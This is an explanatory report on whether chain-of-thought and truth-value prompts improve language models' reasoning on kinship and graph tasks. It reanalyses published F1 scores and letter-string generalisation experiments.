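# Do chain-of-thought and truth-value prompts improve language models' logical reasoning on out-of-distribution relational tasks?

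## Relational tasks, the two kinds of prompt, and what "out of distribution" means

A relational task gives basic relations between objects and asks for further relations that follow from them. For example, if Anna is Ben's mother and Clara is Anna's sister, then Clara is Ben's aunt. Researchers like to test reasoning with these tasks because every question has a definite answer and a short program can generate as many new cases as they want. Two common kinds are kinship problems, in which the objects are people, and graph problems, in which the objects are points and the basic relation is a link between two points. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019) used a set of both kinds in *Neural Logic Machines*, and later work reused it. Its questions include who is whose uncle and which points are connected by a path of at most four links.

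A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Users give it a task in a prompt, and the prompt's form can affect how well the model does. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In truth-value prompting, the user gives the model the relations as tables of 0s and 1s and asks for an answer in the same form. *LLMs for Relational Reasoning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests both kinds of prompt on family trees and graphs, and is the source of the small family used below.

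### A family of four

The father is P0, the mother is P1, and their two daughters are P2 and P3. Eight sentences contain everything known about them: P1 is the mother of P2; P2 is a daughter of P1; P1 is the mother of P3; P3 is a daughter of P1; P0 is the father of P2; P2 is a daughter of P0; P0 is the father of P3; P3 is a daughter of P0.

Logicians would write these facts with predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of given objects. IsMother(x, y) is true when y is the mother of x, so IsMother(P2, P1) is true and IsMother(P1, P2) is false. Some readers will be used to the opposite order, in which x is the mother of y. The kinship problems start from four predicates (IsMother, IsFather, IsSon and IsDaughter) and ask the model to work out another, called the target predicate. Here the target is HasSister(x), which is true when x has a sister.

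A truth-value matrix holds the same information as the sentences. It has a row and a column for each person, with a 1 in row x and column y if the predicate is true of x and y, and a 0 otherwise.

| Row x | IsMother(x, y), for y = P0, P1, P2, P3 | IsDaughter(x, y), for y = P0, P1, P2, P3 |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| P1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| P2 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| P3 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

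P0 presumably had a mother, but she is not in the table, so his row under IsMother is all zeros. This follows the closed-world assumption, under which anything the facts do not make true counts as false. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes this assumption as the usual practice in the field.

The target follows from the basic predicates by a rule:

HasSister(x) ← there exist y and z such that IsMother(x, z) and IsDaughter(z, y), and y is not x.

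The left side is true whenever the right side is, and "there exist" means that one fitting pair of y and z is enough. For x = P2, the IsMother row has a single 1, in column P1, so z = P1. P1's row under IsDaughter has 1s in columns P2 and P3. Since P2 is x, y must be P3, so P2 has a sister. The same two look-ups for P3 give y = P2, so P3 has a sister too. P0 and P1 have no mother in the table, so the rule doesn't give them a sister. The answer, in order from P0 to P3, is [0, 0, 1, 1].

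The whole derivation can also be written as arithmetic. Multiplying two entries gives 1 only if both are 1, so multiplication computes "and". Taking a maximum gives 1 if any candidate is 1, so Dong and colleagues use it to compute "there exists". HasSister(x) is therefore the maximum of IsMother(x, z) × IsDaughter(z, y) over all z and all y other than x.

Without the condition "y is not x", every girl with a mother in the table would be her own sister. Li and colleagues print the rule without it. Dong and colleagues don't need it, because in their system different variables always stand for different objects. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the condition but also requires x to be someone's daughter, so, read literally, its rule implies that a boy can't have a sister.

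### Finding the rule

So far, the rule has been given. In inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, the system has to find it. The system receives background facts, positive examples (cases where the target is true) and negative examples (cases where it is false). Cropper and Dumančić describe the goal as finding a set of logical rules that, together with the background facts, entails as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative examples as possible. In the strict form stated by Li and colleagues, the rules must entail all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

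The family of four supplies two positive examples, P2 and P3, and two negative ones, P0 and P1. These are not enough to identify the correct rule, because "x has a sister if x has a mother" also fits all four people, as does the faulty rule that lets a girl be her own sister. Adding a second family with an only daughter eliminates both rules, because she has a mother but no sister. Examples narrow down the possible rules only if they include cases on which the rules disagree.

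By contrast, when someone asks a language model in ordinary English who has a sister, the word "sister" already conveys most of the rule. The model then only has to apply the rule to the facts.

### The same question in three prompts

Most prompts in this research contain exemplars, which are solved examples placed before the new problem. The model's parameters do not change. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two styles of prompting. In standard prompting, each exemplar is a question followed by its answer, and chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning between them. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an exemplar that gave only a final number, the model answered 27. After an exemplar that spelled out its additions, the model wrote 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

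The three styles look like this with the family of four as the exemplar. A new family would follow in the same format, with its answer left blank.

| Style | Facts and question in the exemplar | Answer in the exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The eight sentences, then "Who has a sister?" | P2 has a sister; P3 has a sister. |
| Chain-of-thought | The eight sentences, then "Who has a sister?" | P1 is P2's mother and P3 is P1's daughter, so P2 has a sister. P1 is P3's mother and P2 is P1's daughter, so P3 has a sister. |
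| Truth-value | IsMother = [[0,0,0,0],[0,0,0,0],[0,1,0,0],[0,1,0,0]]; IsDaughter = [[0,0,1,1],[0,0,1,1],[0,0,0,0],[0,0,0,0]] | [0,0,1,1] |

Chain-of-thought prompting adds only reasoning steps, while truth-value prompting changes only the notation. Researchers can combine the two or leave out the solved examples. For example, So and colleagues give the model the facts as sentences and ask for brief reasoning followed by an answer in matrix form, with no solved examples. This report counts their method as chain-of-thought rather than truth-value prompting because the prompt doesn't present the facts as tables.

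Matrices also make the task harder in a way that has little to do with logic. An answer in sentences needs one line for each true pair, while a matrix needs an entry for every possible pair. That makes 16 entries for four people and 400 for twenty, and nearly all of them are 0. A model can correctly identify who is whose uncle and still lose track of its position in the matrix. A matrix of the wrong shape scores zero in So and colleagues' evaluation, even if its entries are otherwise correct.

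### Why the scores are F1 scores

Plain accuracy is a poor measure because most entries in the target matrix are 0. For example, in a family of ten, the matrix for IsUncle(x, y) has 100 entries. If four of them are 1, a model that fills in 0 everywhere finds no uncles but still has 96% accuracy.

Precision and recall look only at the 1s. Precision is the share of the model's 1s that are correct. Recall is the share of the true 1s that the model found. Suppose a second model marks five pairs, of which three are right. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and since it found three of the four true pairs its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

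F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

This model has three wrong entries (two false uncles and one missed), so its accuracy is 97%. The two models' accuracies differ by one percentage point, but their F1 scores are 0 and 0.67.

Dong and colleagues' results show this problem. They tested a memory network, an older kind of neural network that looks up facts in a store, on IsUncle in families of 100. It scored 96.0% when every pair counted equally but 64.0% on macro accuracy, which gives the true pairs and the false pairs equal weight. If uncle pairs were rare in those families, as they usually are, the network found only about three in ten of them.

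F1 also has a weakness, because the score a model gets by answering 1 for everybody depends on how common the 1s are. In the family of four, half the people have a sister, so this model has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score is 0.67, the same as that of the reasonably good uncle-finding model above. Scores on HasSister and IsUncle are therefore not directly comparable, and it is safest to compare prompts within a single task.

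### Four ways for a test to differ

A problem is in-distribution when it comes from the same range of problems as the exemplars or the training data (Li and colleagues write IID, for "independent and identically distributed"), and out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it falls outside that range. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of several hundred papers, defines the idea formally. Problems x and answers y have a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and either factor can change. If only p(x) changes, the problems are unfamiliar but the rule relating them to answers stays the same. If p(y | x) changes, the same problem has a different answer. For example, the eight facts above go with [0, 0, 1, 1] if the target is "has a sister" and with [1, 1, 0, 0] if it is "has a daughter". When the prompt names the target, that name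 becomes part of the problem, so the two answers no longer conflict.

For relational tasks, it helps to specify what has changed, because results on one kind of change may not apply to another.

The simplest shift is in size, as when the exemplars show families of ten and the test shows a family of twenty. HasSister still takes two look-ups per person, but there are more facts to search and more people to answer for. Li and colleagues use OOD to mean only this kind of shift. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built around kinds of generalisation, has a mathematical counterpart in which a model is trained to count rectangles in an octagon and then tested on a dodecagon.

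A test can also ask for a new combination of known steps. In these benchmarks, a person's maternal great-uncle is their mother's uncle, so IsMGUncle(x, y) holds if there is a z such that IsMother(x, z) and IsUncle(z, y). A model may have seen examples of mothers and examples of uncles, but never the two steps in sequence. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, create the same situation with strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The model is trained on doing the replacement twice and on combining the two operations in either order, then tested on doing the move twice.

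When a problem requires a new rule, the examples lack a step needed to solve it. Zhao and colleagues test this by training only on replacing letters and testing on moving them. In the graph problems, a model might see examples about which points a path connects and then have to say which points have exactly two links. Following paths doesn't help with that, because the model has to count a point's links and check that there is no third. Sun and colleagues use a version in which the familiar method becomes impractical. Their training problems can be solved by listing the cases one by one, while the test problems call for counting everything and subtracting what should not be there. The line between a new rule and a new combination is blurry because it depends on what counts as a step, and a detailed enough description turns almost any rule into a combination of things already seen.

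Finally, the wording can change while the logic stays the same. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) writes each of 500 kinship problems in two versions. In ordinary words, Ben is a parent of Eric, Julia and Ben are siblings, and the question is how Julia is related to Eric. The other version defines "nuk" as the parent relation and "wug" as the sibling relation, then states nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). The answer to both is "aunt". The definitions make the second prompt longer, so wording is not the only difference.

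Truth-value prompting itself changes how problems are worded. Text about mothers and daughters is common, but families written as lists of 0s and 1s are presumably rare. Switching an experiment from sentences to matrices may therefore move every problem further from the model's training data, even problems the same size as the exemplars.

### Outside the exemplars, or outside the training data

A test can be OOD relative to the exemplars in the prompt or to the model's training data. Anyone can read the prompt and confirm that the exemplars show ten people while the test shows twenty, but this doesn't establish whether the model saw twenty-person families, or this very puzzle with its solution, during training. For a small network trained from scratch on ten examples, the exemplars are the training data, so the distinction disappears. For a language model, a test can differ greatly from the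 exemplars and still closely resemble the training data.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a task is out of distribution for a commercial model. In 2022, Hupkes and colleagues used the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume training and test data differ without checking, sometimes because the training data are not public. Access has not become much easier since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least, and listed poor reporting of the overlap between training and test data as a continuing problem. Using invented words doesn't guarantee that a task is new to the model either. "Wug" has been a stock nonsense word in psycholinguistics since 1958, and a model trained on much of the internet has very probably seen it.

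Researchers who train a model themselves can know exactly what its training data contains. Zhao and colleagues do this with models of between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, trained only on their strings of letters. That data includes no sentences about mothers or sisters, so it is debatable how closely the models' failures resemble those of models trained on millions of such sentences.

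## The 2024 test of chain-of-thought on family trees and graphs

In January 2024, Li and colleagues released a paper that tested chain-of-thought prompting on relational tasks. They presented it that April at a workshop in Lisbon on language models for code. They concluded that the technique is "not generally effective" on such tasks and sometimes makes answers much worse. The five language models they tested date from 2023 and have long since been surpassed, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do. But the experiment tried both chain-of-thought and truth-value prompts on the same models at two problem sizes, and the detailed results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests.

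### Nine tasks at two sizes

Li and colleagues used nine target predicates. Five concern families: HasFather, HasSister, IsGrandparent, IsUncle and IsMGUncle (maternal great-uncle). The other four concern graphs. 4-Connectivity(x, y) is true if a path of at most four links joins points x and y, and 6-Connectivity allows up to six. 1-Outdegree(x) is true if x has exactly one link, and 2-Outdegree(x) if it has exactly two.

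One program generated the families and graphs as truth-value matrices and computed the correct answers. Another turned the matrices into sentences, which the researchers gave to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and to the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They also used the matrices themselves as prompts, which gave worse results on families and mixed results on graphs.

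Each prompt began with examples about families of ten people or graphs of ten points and ended with a new problem, which had either ten people or points (n = 10, in-distribution) or twenty (n = 20, out-of-distribution). For each task and size, the researchers used ten new problems, one per query, and reported an F1 score.

The rules are the same at both sizes, but a model looking for uncles has about four times as many ordered pairs to consider among twenty people (20 × 19 = 380) as among ten (10 × 9 = 90). For HasSister, the number of candidates only doubles, from 10 to 20.

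### A small network for comparison

The researchers ran the same tests on a differentiable logic machine (DLM), a small neural network for learning logical rules. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues built the DLM from units that each imitate a step of logic (*Differentiable Logic Machines*, 2021). A unit takes two weighted mixtures of the available predicates, with the weights in each mixture adding up to 1. "And" is multiplication and "there exists" is a maximum, as in the arithmetic for HasSister above. An "or" unit computes a + b − ab, where a and b are the values of the two mixtures, so the result is 1 if either value is 1. Negation is 1 − a.

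Training adjusts the weights. If it goes well, nearly all the weight in each mixture ends up on one predicate, perhaps IsMother in one and IsDaughter in the other. A person can then read the rule off the network. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of people, so a network trained on families of ten can run unchanged on families of twenty.

The DLM in this experiment had about 60,000 parameters, while the smaller Llama model had more than 100,000 times as many. Training the DLM took 429 MiB of graphics memory, compared with 36,957 MiB just to load that Llama model. Li and colleagues trained the DLM on the same ten solved problems per task that the language models saw as standard exemplars, but the DLM received them only as matrices, without words such as "uncle".

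### The scores

In the table, each cell for a language model gives the F1 score, in percent, with standard prompting and then with chain-of-thought prompting. Li and colleagues don't average across tasks, so the means in the last row were calculated separately using their figures, weighting every task equally.

| Task | GPT-4, n = 10 | GPT-4, n = 20 | GPT-4 Turbo, n = 10 | GPT-4 Turbo, n = 20 | DLM, n = 10 | DLM, n = 20 |
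|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HasFather | 100.00 → 100.00 | 99.60 → 100.00 | 100.00 → 100.00 | 99.17 → 99.57 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| HasSister | 70.61 → 79.88 | 81.18 → 73.60 | 74.17 → 86.39 | 81.41 → 76.26 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| IsGrandparent | 45.83 → 70.32 | 13.98 → 39.02 | 57.00 → 63.57 | 35.42 → 38.38 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| IsUncle | 49.05 → 96.67 | 10.15 → 16.35 | 26.67 → 44.44 | 17.08 → 23.84 | 85.00 | 29.32 |
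| IsMGUncle | 48.33 → 40.00 | 16.67 → 4.68 | 10.00 → 10.00 | 10.00 → 10.00 | 55.24 | 11.33 |
| 4-Connectivity | 73.28 → 79.78 | 12.08 → 19.33 | 62.43 → 26.00 | 11.77 → 3.44 | 80.82 | 56.58 |
| 6-Connectivity | 73.98 → 86.31 | 37.85 → 11.46 | 63.01 → 54.82 | 1.43 → 3.50 | 83.26 | 62.95 |
| 1-Outdegree | 57.77 → 38.19 | 64.47 → 38.45 | 100.00 → 86.39 | 100.00 → 83.18 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 2-Outdegree | 86.67 → 76.67 | 75.74 → 19.16 | 88.57 → 100.00 | 86.59 → 89.24 | 100.00 | 70.73 |
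| Mean (own calculation) | 67.3 → 74.2 | 45.7 → 35.8 | 64.7 → 63.5 | 49.2 → 47.5 | 89.4 | 70.1 |

The other three models did much worse. On IsUncle and IsMGUncle, 23 of their 24 scores are below 4%, and the exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo's 23.33% on IsUncle with chain-of-thought prompting at n = 10. It is hard to tell which prompt is better when a model scores near zero with both.

The DLM has the highest average at both sizes, but GPT-4 beat it on IsUncle at n = 10 when the prompt included steps, and GPT-4 Turbo beat it on 2-Outdegree at n = 20 with either prompt. The DLM's score on IsUncle fell from 85.00% to 29.32%. The correct rule would score 100% at any size, so the network must have learned something that only approximates the rule in small families.

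Ten training families may have been too few. Zimmer and colleagues reported 100% on both IsUncle and IsMGUncle for the best of ten training runs. A system that has learned the right rule and applies it mechanically can handle larger families than those it was trained on. An earlier network by Dong and colleagues, on which the DLM builds, scored 100% on all five family tasks when they trained it on families of 20 and tested it on families of 100.

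### Uncles and grandparents

The largest gain from chain-of-thought prompting in the experiment was GPT-4's on IsUncle. For families of 10 people (n = 10), its score rose from 49.05% with standard prompting to 96.67% with steps in the exemplar, a gain of about 48 points. Nine perfect answers and one with an F1 score of 0.67 would produce the higher score. For families of 20, the score rose only from 10.15% to 16.35%, or about 6 points.

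Written steps sometimes helped even in families larger than those in the exemplars. On IsGrandparent, they raised GPT-4's score by 24 points at n = 10 and 25 points at n = 20, though its score at n = 20 was still only 39.02%. GPT-4 Turbo gained on both relations at both sizes, by 3 to 18 points.

The paper reports only F1, not precision and recall separately, so readers can't tell how GPT-4 went wrong in the larger families. Suppose a family of twenty contains 12 uncle pairs. A model that stops after listing one correct pair has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/12, which gives an F1 of about 0.15. A model that mixes up the relationships and lists 12 pairs, 2 of them correct, has a precision and recall of 1/6, which gives an F1 of about 0.17. Both scores are close to GPT-4's.

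### Averages across the nine tasks

Averaged over all nine tasks, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's score by 6.9 points at n = 10 and lowered it by 10.0 points at n = 20. A single task accounts for much of each change, so the averages are limited evidence that written steps help on problems of a familiar size and hurt on larger ones. Without IsUncle, the gain at n = 10 is 1.8 points. Without 2-Outdegree, where GPT-4 fell from 75.74% to 19.16%, the loss at n = 20 is 4.1 points.

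The changes also vary greatly between tasks. At n = 10, they range from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 48, so the mean change of about 7 points has a standard error just as large. At n = 20, the standard error is about 8 points. Neither mean change is large enough to rule out chance, and GPT-4 Turbo's average hardly changed at either size.

A clearer pattern appears when the tasks are split by whether each answer concerns a single person or point, or a pair. HasFather, HasSister and the two Outdegree tasks are in the first group, and the other five are in the second. GPT-4's means for the two groups, again calculated from the published scores, are as follows.

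| Kind of question | Standard, n = 10 | Chain-of-thought, n = 10 | Standard, n = 20 | Chain-of-thought, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person or point (4 tasks) | 78.8 | 73.7 | 80.2 | 57.8 |
| Pairs (5 tasks) | 58.1 | 74.6 | 18.1 | 18.2 |

With standard prompting, doubling the size did not change the average score on questions about single people or points, but the average on pairs fell by more than two thirds. GPT-4 Turbo's standard scores similarly went from 90.7% to 91.8% on single objects and from 43.8% to 15.1% on pairs. The models struggled when they had to search hundreds of pairs and perhaps write out a long list of them, not simply because the family or graph was larger.

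Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's average on questions about pairs by 16.5 points at n = 10 but did not raise it at n = 20. The drop in GPT-4's overall average with chain-of-thought at n = 20 came entirely from the questions about single objects, mostly the two Outdegree tasks.

### Where written steps went with lower scores

Li and colleagues cite GPT-4 Turbo's results on 1-Outdegree as evidence that chain-of-thought prompting can hurt performance. The model scored 100% at both n = 10 and n = 20 with standard prompting, but 86.39% and 83.18% with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4's score on the same task fell even more, by about 20 points at n = 10 and 26 at n = 20.

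GPT-4 Turbo's chain-of-thought score at n = 10 is 86.39% on both 1-Outdegree and HasSister. Two averages of ten scores can agree to four digits by chance, but a copying error is also possible. Neither the drop at n = 20 nor GPT-4's losses depend on that number.

The results include larger losses than the one the researchers chose. GPT-4's score on 2-Outdegree at n = 20 fell by 57 percentage points, and GPT-4 Turbo's on 4-Connectivity at n = 10 fell by 36. But GPT-4 Turbo improved on 2-Outdegree at both sizes, reaching 100% at n = 10. The same model got better at finding points with two links and worse at finding points with one, which would be odd if writing steps were a bad way to count links.

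### Ten exemplars against one

The standard prompts contained ten examples, while the chain-of-thought prompts contained only one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' limits on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. They give limits of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2, 8,192 for GPT-4 and 32,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo presumably had room for more than one chain-of-thought example.

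Two things therefore changed at once, and either could have caused a drop in score. The printed HasSister prompt shows what a model might lose with nine fewer exemplars. Its one exemplar has two sisters, and the reasoning covers only them. Each has a mother who has another daughter, so each has a sister. The exemplar doesn't show how to conclude that someone has no sister. The test question then describes a family with an only daughter, where the right answer is that nobody has a sister. A prompt with ten families would probably have included a case like that.

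Ruling points out is even more important in the Outdegree tasks, because a point with two links qualifies only if it has no third. If the exemplars for those tasks also justified only the positive answers, they didn't show the model how to rule points out. This could explain GPT-4's sharp drop on 2-Outdegree without any general weakness in written reasoning, though GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on the same task counts against this explanation.

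Using fewer exemplars can also help. Ten solved problems probably filled much of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window, especially when the problem to be solved had size 20. The 7-billion-parameter model's mean at n = 20 rose from 12.9% to 19.0% with chain-of-thought prompting, and the shorter prompt may explain part of the gain.

The confound weakens the evidence that chain-of-thought does harm more than the evidence that it helps. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4 nearly doubled its score on uncles at n = 10 despite seeing one exemplar instead of ten. Unless the longer standard prompt itself lowered the score, the reasoning steps must have helped more than nine extra exemplars. Testing a standard prompt with one exemplar would have settled the question, but the researchers report no such test.

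### Steps in the standard answers

Li and colleagues use two wrong answers to IsUncle questions to illustrate how the models failed. In the first, the facts given for a family of ten include that P8 is P3's mother and that P3 is P8's daughter. GPT-4's answer lists P8 as both the father and the mother of P3, labels this a contradiction, and still gives a list of uncles. The researchers describe this error as reasoning that conflicts with the input.

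The other answer, from GPT-4 Turbo, concerns a family of twenty. The model labels P0 and P5 as each other's uncles, which the researchers describe as a conflict with common sense. Its stated reason is that both have P13 and P19 as parents. That would make them siblings, so the model seems to have identified two brothers and mislabelled them as uncles.

Both answers were replies to standard prompts, which asked only for a list of who is whose uncle, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote out their reasoning before giving the list. So, at least for these two models, the experiment partly compares steps written unprompted with steps written after an exemplar. The researchers don't report how often models wrote steps unprompted. If they did so often, the table understates how much writing steps helps or hurts.

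The mistakes are also basic. One is misreading a parent's sex and the other is confusing two relations, and either can happen without a long chain of deductions. A family of twenty has more facts to misread, and one mistake about a parent can produce several incorrect uncle relations.

### Ten test problems per score

Every score in the table is based on ten test problems, so a single problem can change a score by up to ten percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 10.00% on IsMGUncle in all four cells, which is what it would get by answering one problem perfectly and getting nothing right on the other nine. The paper gives no error bars.

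GPT-4's 48-point gain on IsUncle at n = 10 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the two prompts had been tested on separate sets of ten problems, the gain's standard error would be roughly 17 points even if every answer scored either 0 or 1, which is when scores vary most. The gain is nearly three times that. It is the largest of many comparisons, though, so it is more likely than the others to be inflated by chance.

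The 6-point gain at n = 20 could be due to chance, since its standard error would be 6.7 points even if individual scores had a standard deviation of only 15 points. GPT-4's 8-point losses on IsMGUncle at n = 10 and HasSister at n = 20 could also be due to chance. In their 2025 follow-up, So and colleagues used 100 problems for each task and size, which cuts the standard error to about a third.

### Errors in the printed rules

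Several of the rules in the paper are wrong as printed. The HasSister rule doesn't exclude the person herself, so a girl can count as her own sister. The IsUncle rule has the same error. It defines an uncle as a son of a parent's parent, so a father whose mother or father is in the family counts as his own child's uncle. IsMGUncle builds on IsUncle, so it can classify a maternal grandfather as a great-uncle.

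The printed rule for 1-Outdegree contradicts itself:

1-Outdegree(x) ← there exists y such that, for all z, HasEdge(x, y) and not HasEdge(x, z).

"For all z" includes the case where z is y, so the rule requires x both to have a link to y and not to have one, which is impossible for any point. The rule works only if z must differ from y, and the rule for 2-Outdegree needs a similar condition.

These errors would matter a great deal if the researchers had used the printed rules to compute the correct answers, but for 1-Outdegree they almost certainly didn't. Read literally, that rule makes every answer false, which is hard to reconcile with an exemplar-trained DLM and GPT-4 Turbo both scoring 100% while GPT-4 scored 58%. For IsUncle, GPT-4's score of 96.67% is good evidence that they didn't use the printed rule either. A model that uses "uncle" in the ordinary sense would lose points whenever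 the answer key counted a father as an uncle, so it would be very unlikely to score that high.

HasSister is less clear. If the answer key followed the printed rule, the DLM could learn that rule from its examples and score 100%, while GPT-4 would lose points for using the word "sister" correctly. This would explain why GPT-4, with chain-of-thought prompting at n = 10, did worse on sisters (79.88%) than on uncles (96.67%), although finding an uncle takes more steps. But the printed exemplar suggests that the key was correct, because its reasoning states that P0 "has 1 sister", while the faulty rule would have counted two, P0 herself and P2.

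A correct answer key creates a smaller problem, because F1 is undefined for both of the paper's HasSister test questions. Each family has only one daughter, so nobody has a sister, and with no true answers, recall is zero divided by zero. Researchers have to decide how to score a correct answer of "nobody", and the paper doesn't mention a decision. If that answer earned full marks, a model that named a single false sister would lose all the marks for the problem. Leaving out problems with no true answers, as So and colleagues did, avoids this.

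GPT-4's result on uncles at n = 10 holds up best against these objections. The gain is too large to explain by an unlucky draw of ten problems, it came with fewer exemplars, and the answer key was probably right. The low score at n = 20 is harder to interpret. A family of twenty is larger than any in the exemplars, but it is also a harder problem, with 380 pairs to check instead of 90. Li and colleagues never gave the models exemplars with twenty people, so the effect of an unfamiliar size can't be separated from the effect of a bigger problem.

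## The view that written steps help only near the training data

One explanation for the 2024 results is that a model's written steps imitate solutions in its training data. If so, the steps should help when a new problem is similar enough for a familiar sequence to work, and the benefit should disappear quickly as problems become less similar. GPT-4's gain on IsUncle shrank from 48 points at n = 10 to 6 at n = 20, which fits this prediction.

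Zhao and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in a paper first released in August 2025 and published in revised form in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They argue that success depends on how far the test problems are from the training data, whatever the model's size or architecture. On problems unlike the training data, a model can still write fluent, plausible steps that don't lead to a correct answer, which is why they call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage".

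### Letters instead of families

The letter strings described earlier come from DataAlchemy, an artificial setting that Zhao and colleagues built so that they would know everything in their models' training data. Markers after each string specify the operations to perform on it. The two main operations are called a rotation and a shift here. A rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places away in the alphabet, and a shift moves the first letter to the end.

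Suppose the string is APPL and the markers call for a rotation and then a shift. Rotating turns A into N, P into C and L into Y, so the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step. Shifting NCCY gives the answer, CCYN. The response is an exact match only if both the step and the answer are correct.

Two facts about these operations affect the results. Rotating twice restores the original string, because 13 + 13 = 26. A rotation and a shift also give the same answer in either order. Shifting APPL first gives PPLA, and rotating that gives CCYN again.

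| Pairs of operations in training | Pair in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate-rotate | Rotate-rotate | 100% |
| Rotate-rotate, rotate-shift, shift-rotate | Shift-shift | 0.01% |
| Rotate-rotate | Rotate-shift | 0% |
| Rotate-rotate | Shift-shift | 0% |

In the second row, the model had practised both operations, each in first and second place, but still failed on almost every string when the test combined two shifts. Even its 0.01% score overstates its ability. Zhao and colleagues trace the few successes to strings such as ANAN, which becomes NANA whether one rotates or shifts it, so the wrong operation gives the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score.

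The zeros in the last two rows are much weaker evidence. That training data contained only rotations and never included the marker for a shift, so neither the model nor a person given the same examples could have worked out what the marker meant.

### Correct steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

Zhao and colleagues also scored the intermediate step and the final answer separately.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Step correct | Answer correct |
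|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift-shift | Shift-shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate-rotate | Rotate-rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate-shift only | Shift-rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift-rotate only | Rotate-shift | 0% | 100% |

One failure in the paper shows how the first kind of split can happen. A model trained only on rotate-shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first rotation, but then performed the rotate-shift pair it was trained on, shifting the string to HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP.

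The same habit explains the last two rows. When a model trained only on the opposite order is asked to shift APPL and then rotate it, it first writes NCCY, which is the wrong step. It then reaches the right answer, CCYN, because the order doesn't affect the result.

To check this explanation, the researchers added an operation that reverses the string. Order matters with this operation, because shifting APPL and then reversing it gives ALPP, while reversing it and then shifting it gives PPAL. Models trained on one order and tested on the other scored 0% on both steps and answers. The earlier correct answers had come from a coincidence in the choice of operations.

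This is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to apply whichever operation came next, but weaker evidence that their steps and answers were disconnected. A two-operation problem has only one intermediate step, so "correct reasoning, wrong answer" means that the model did the first operation correctly and the second incorrectly.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in large open models had little causal effect on their answers to benchmark maths questions. But the questions were ordinary test questions, so the finding doesn't show that steps become less useful as problems become less familiar.

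### Other lengths and stray symbols

Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, dropping a letter and keeping to the four-letter length of its training data. Training on text grouped into blocks, which exposed the model to a range of lengths, improved the results.

The number of operations had a similar effect. Models did well on the numbers in their training mix and failed on others, even smaller ones. A model that had always rotated twice couldn't rotate AABD once. It wrote a string of eight letters as its step and then answered AABD, the result of two rotations.

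Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the problems. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols, and insertions did the most damage. The researchers present this as sensitivity to surface format, but some of the changes affect the problem itself. Inserting an unknown symbol makes a four-letter string longer, and the rules don't define how to rotate that symbol.

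### Fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B

Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on two pretrained models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, to see whether the results extend beyond models trained only on letters. They fine-tuned both models (continued their training) on the string problems.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
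| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Problems with an unseen operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation, after fine-tuning on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations, after fine-tuning on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% of symbols disturbed | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% of symbols disturbed | 1.09% | 0.22% |

The pattern closely matches that of the small models, and the larger of the two does worse on new combinations. This is the paper's best support for extending its conclusion to real language models.

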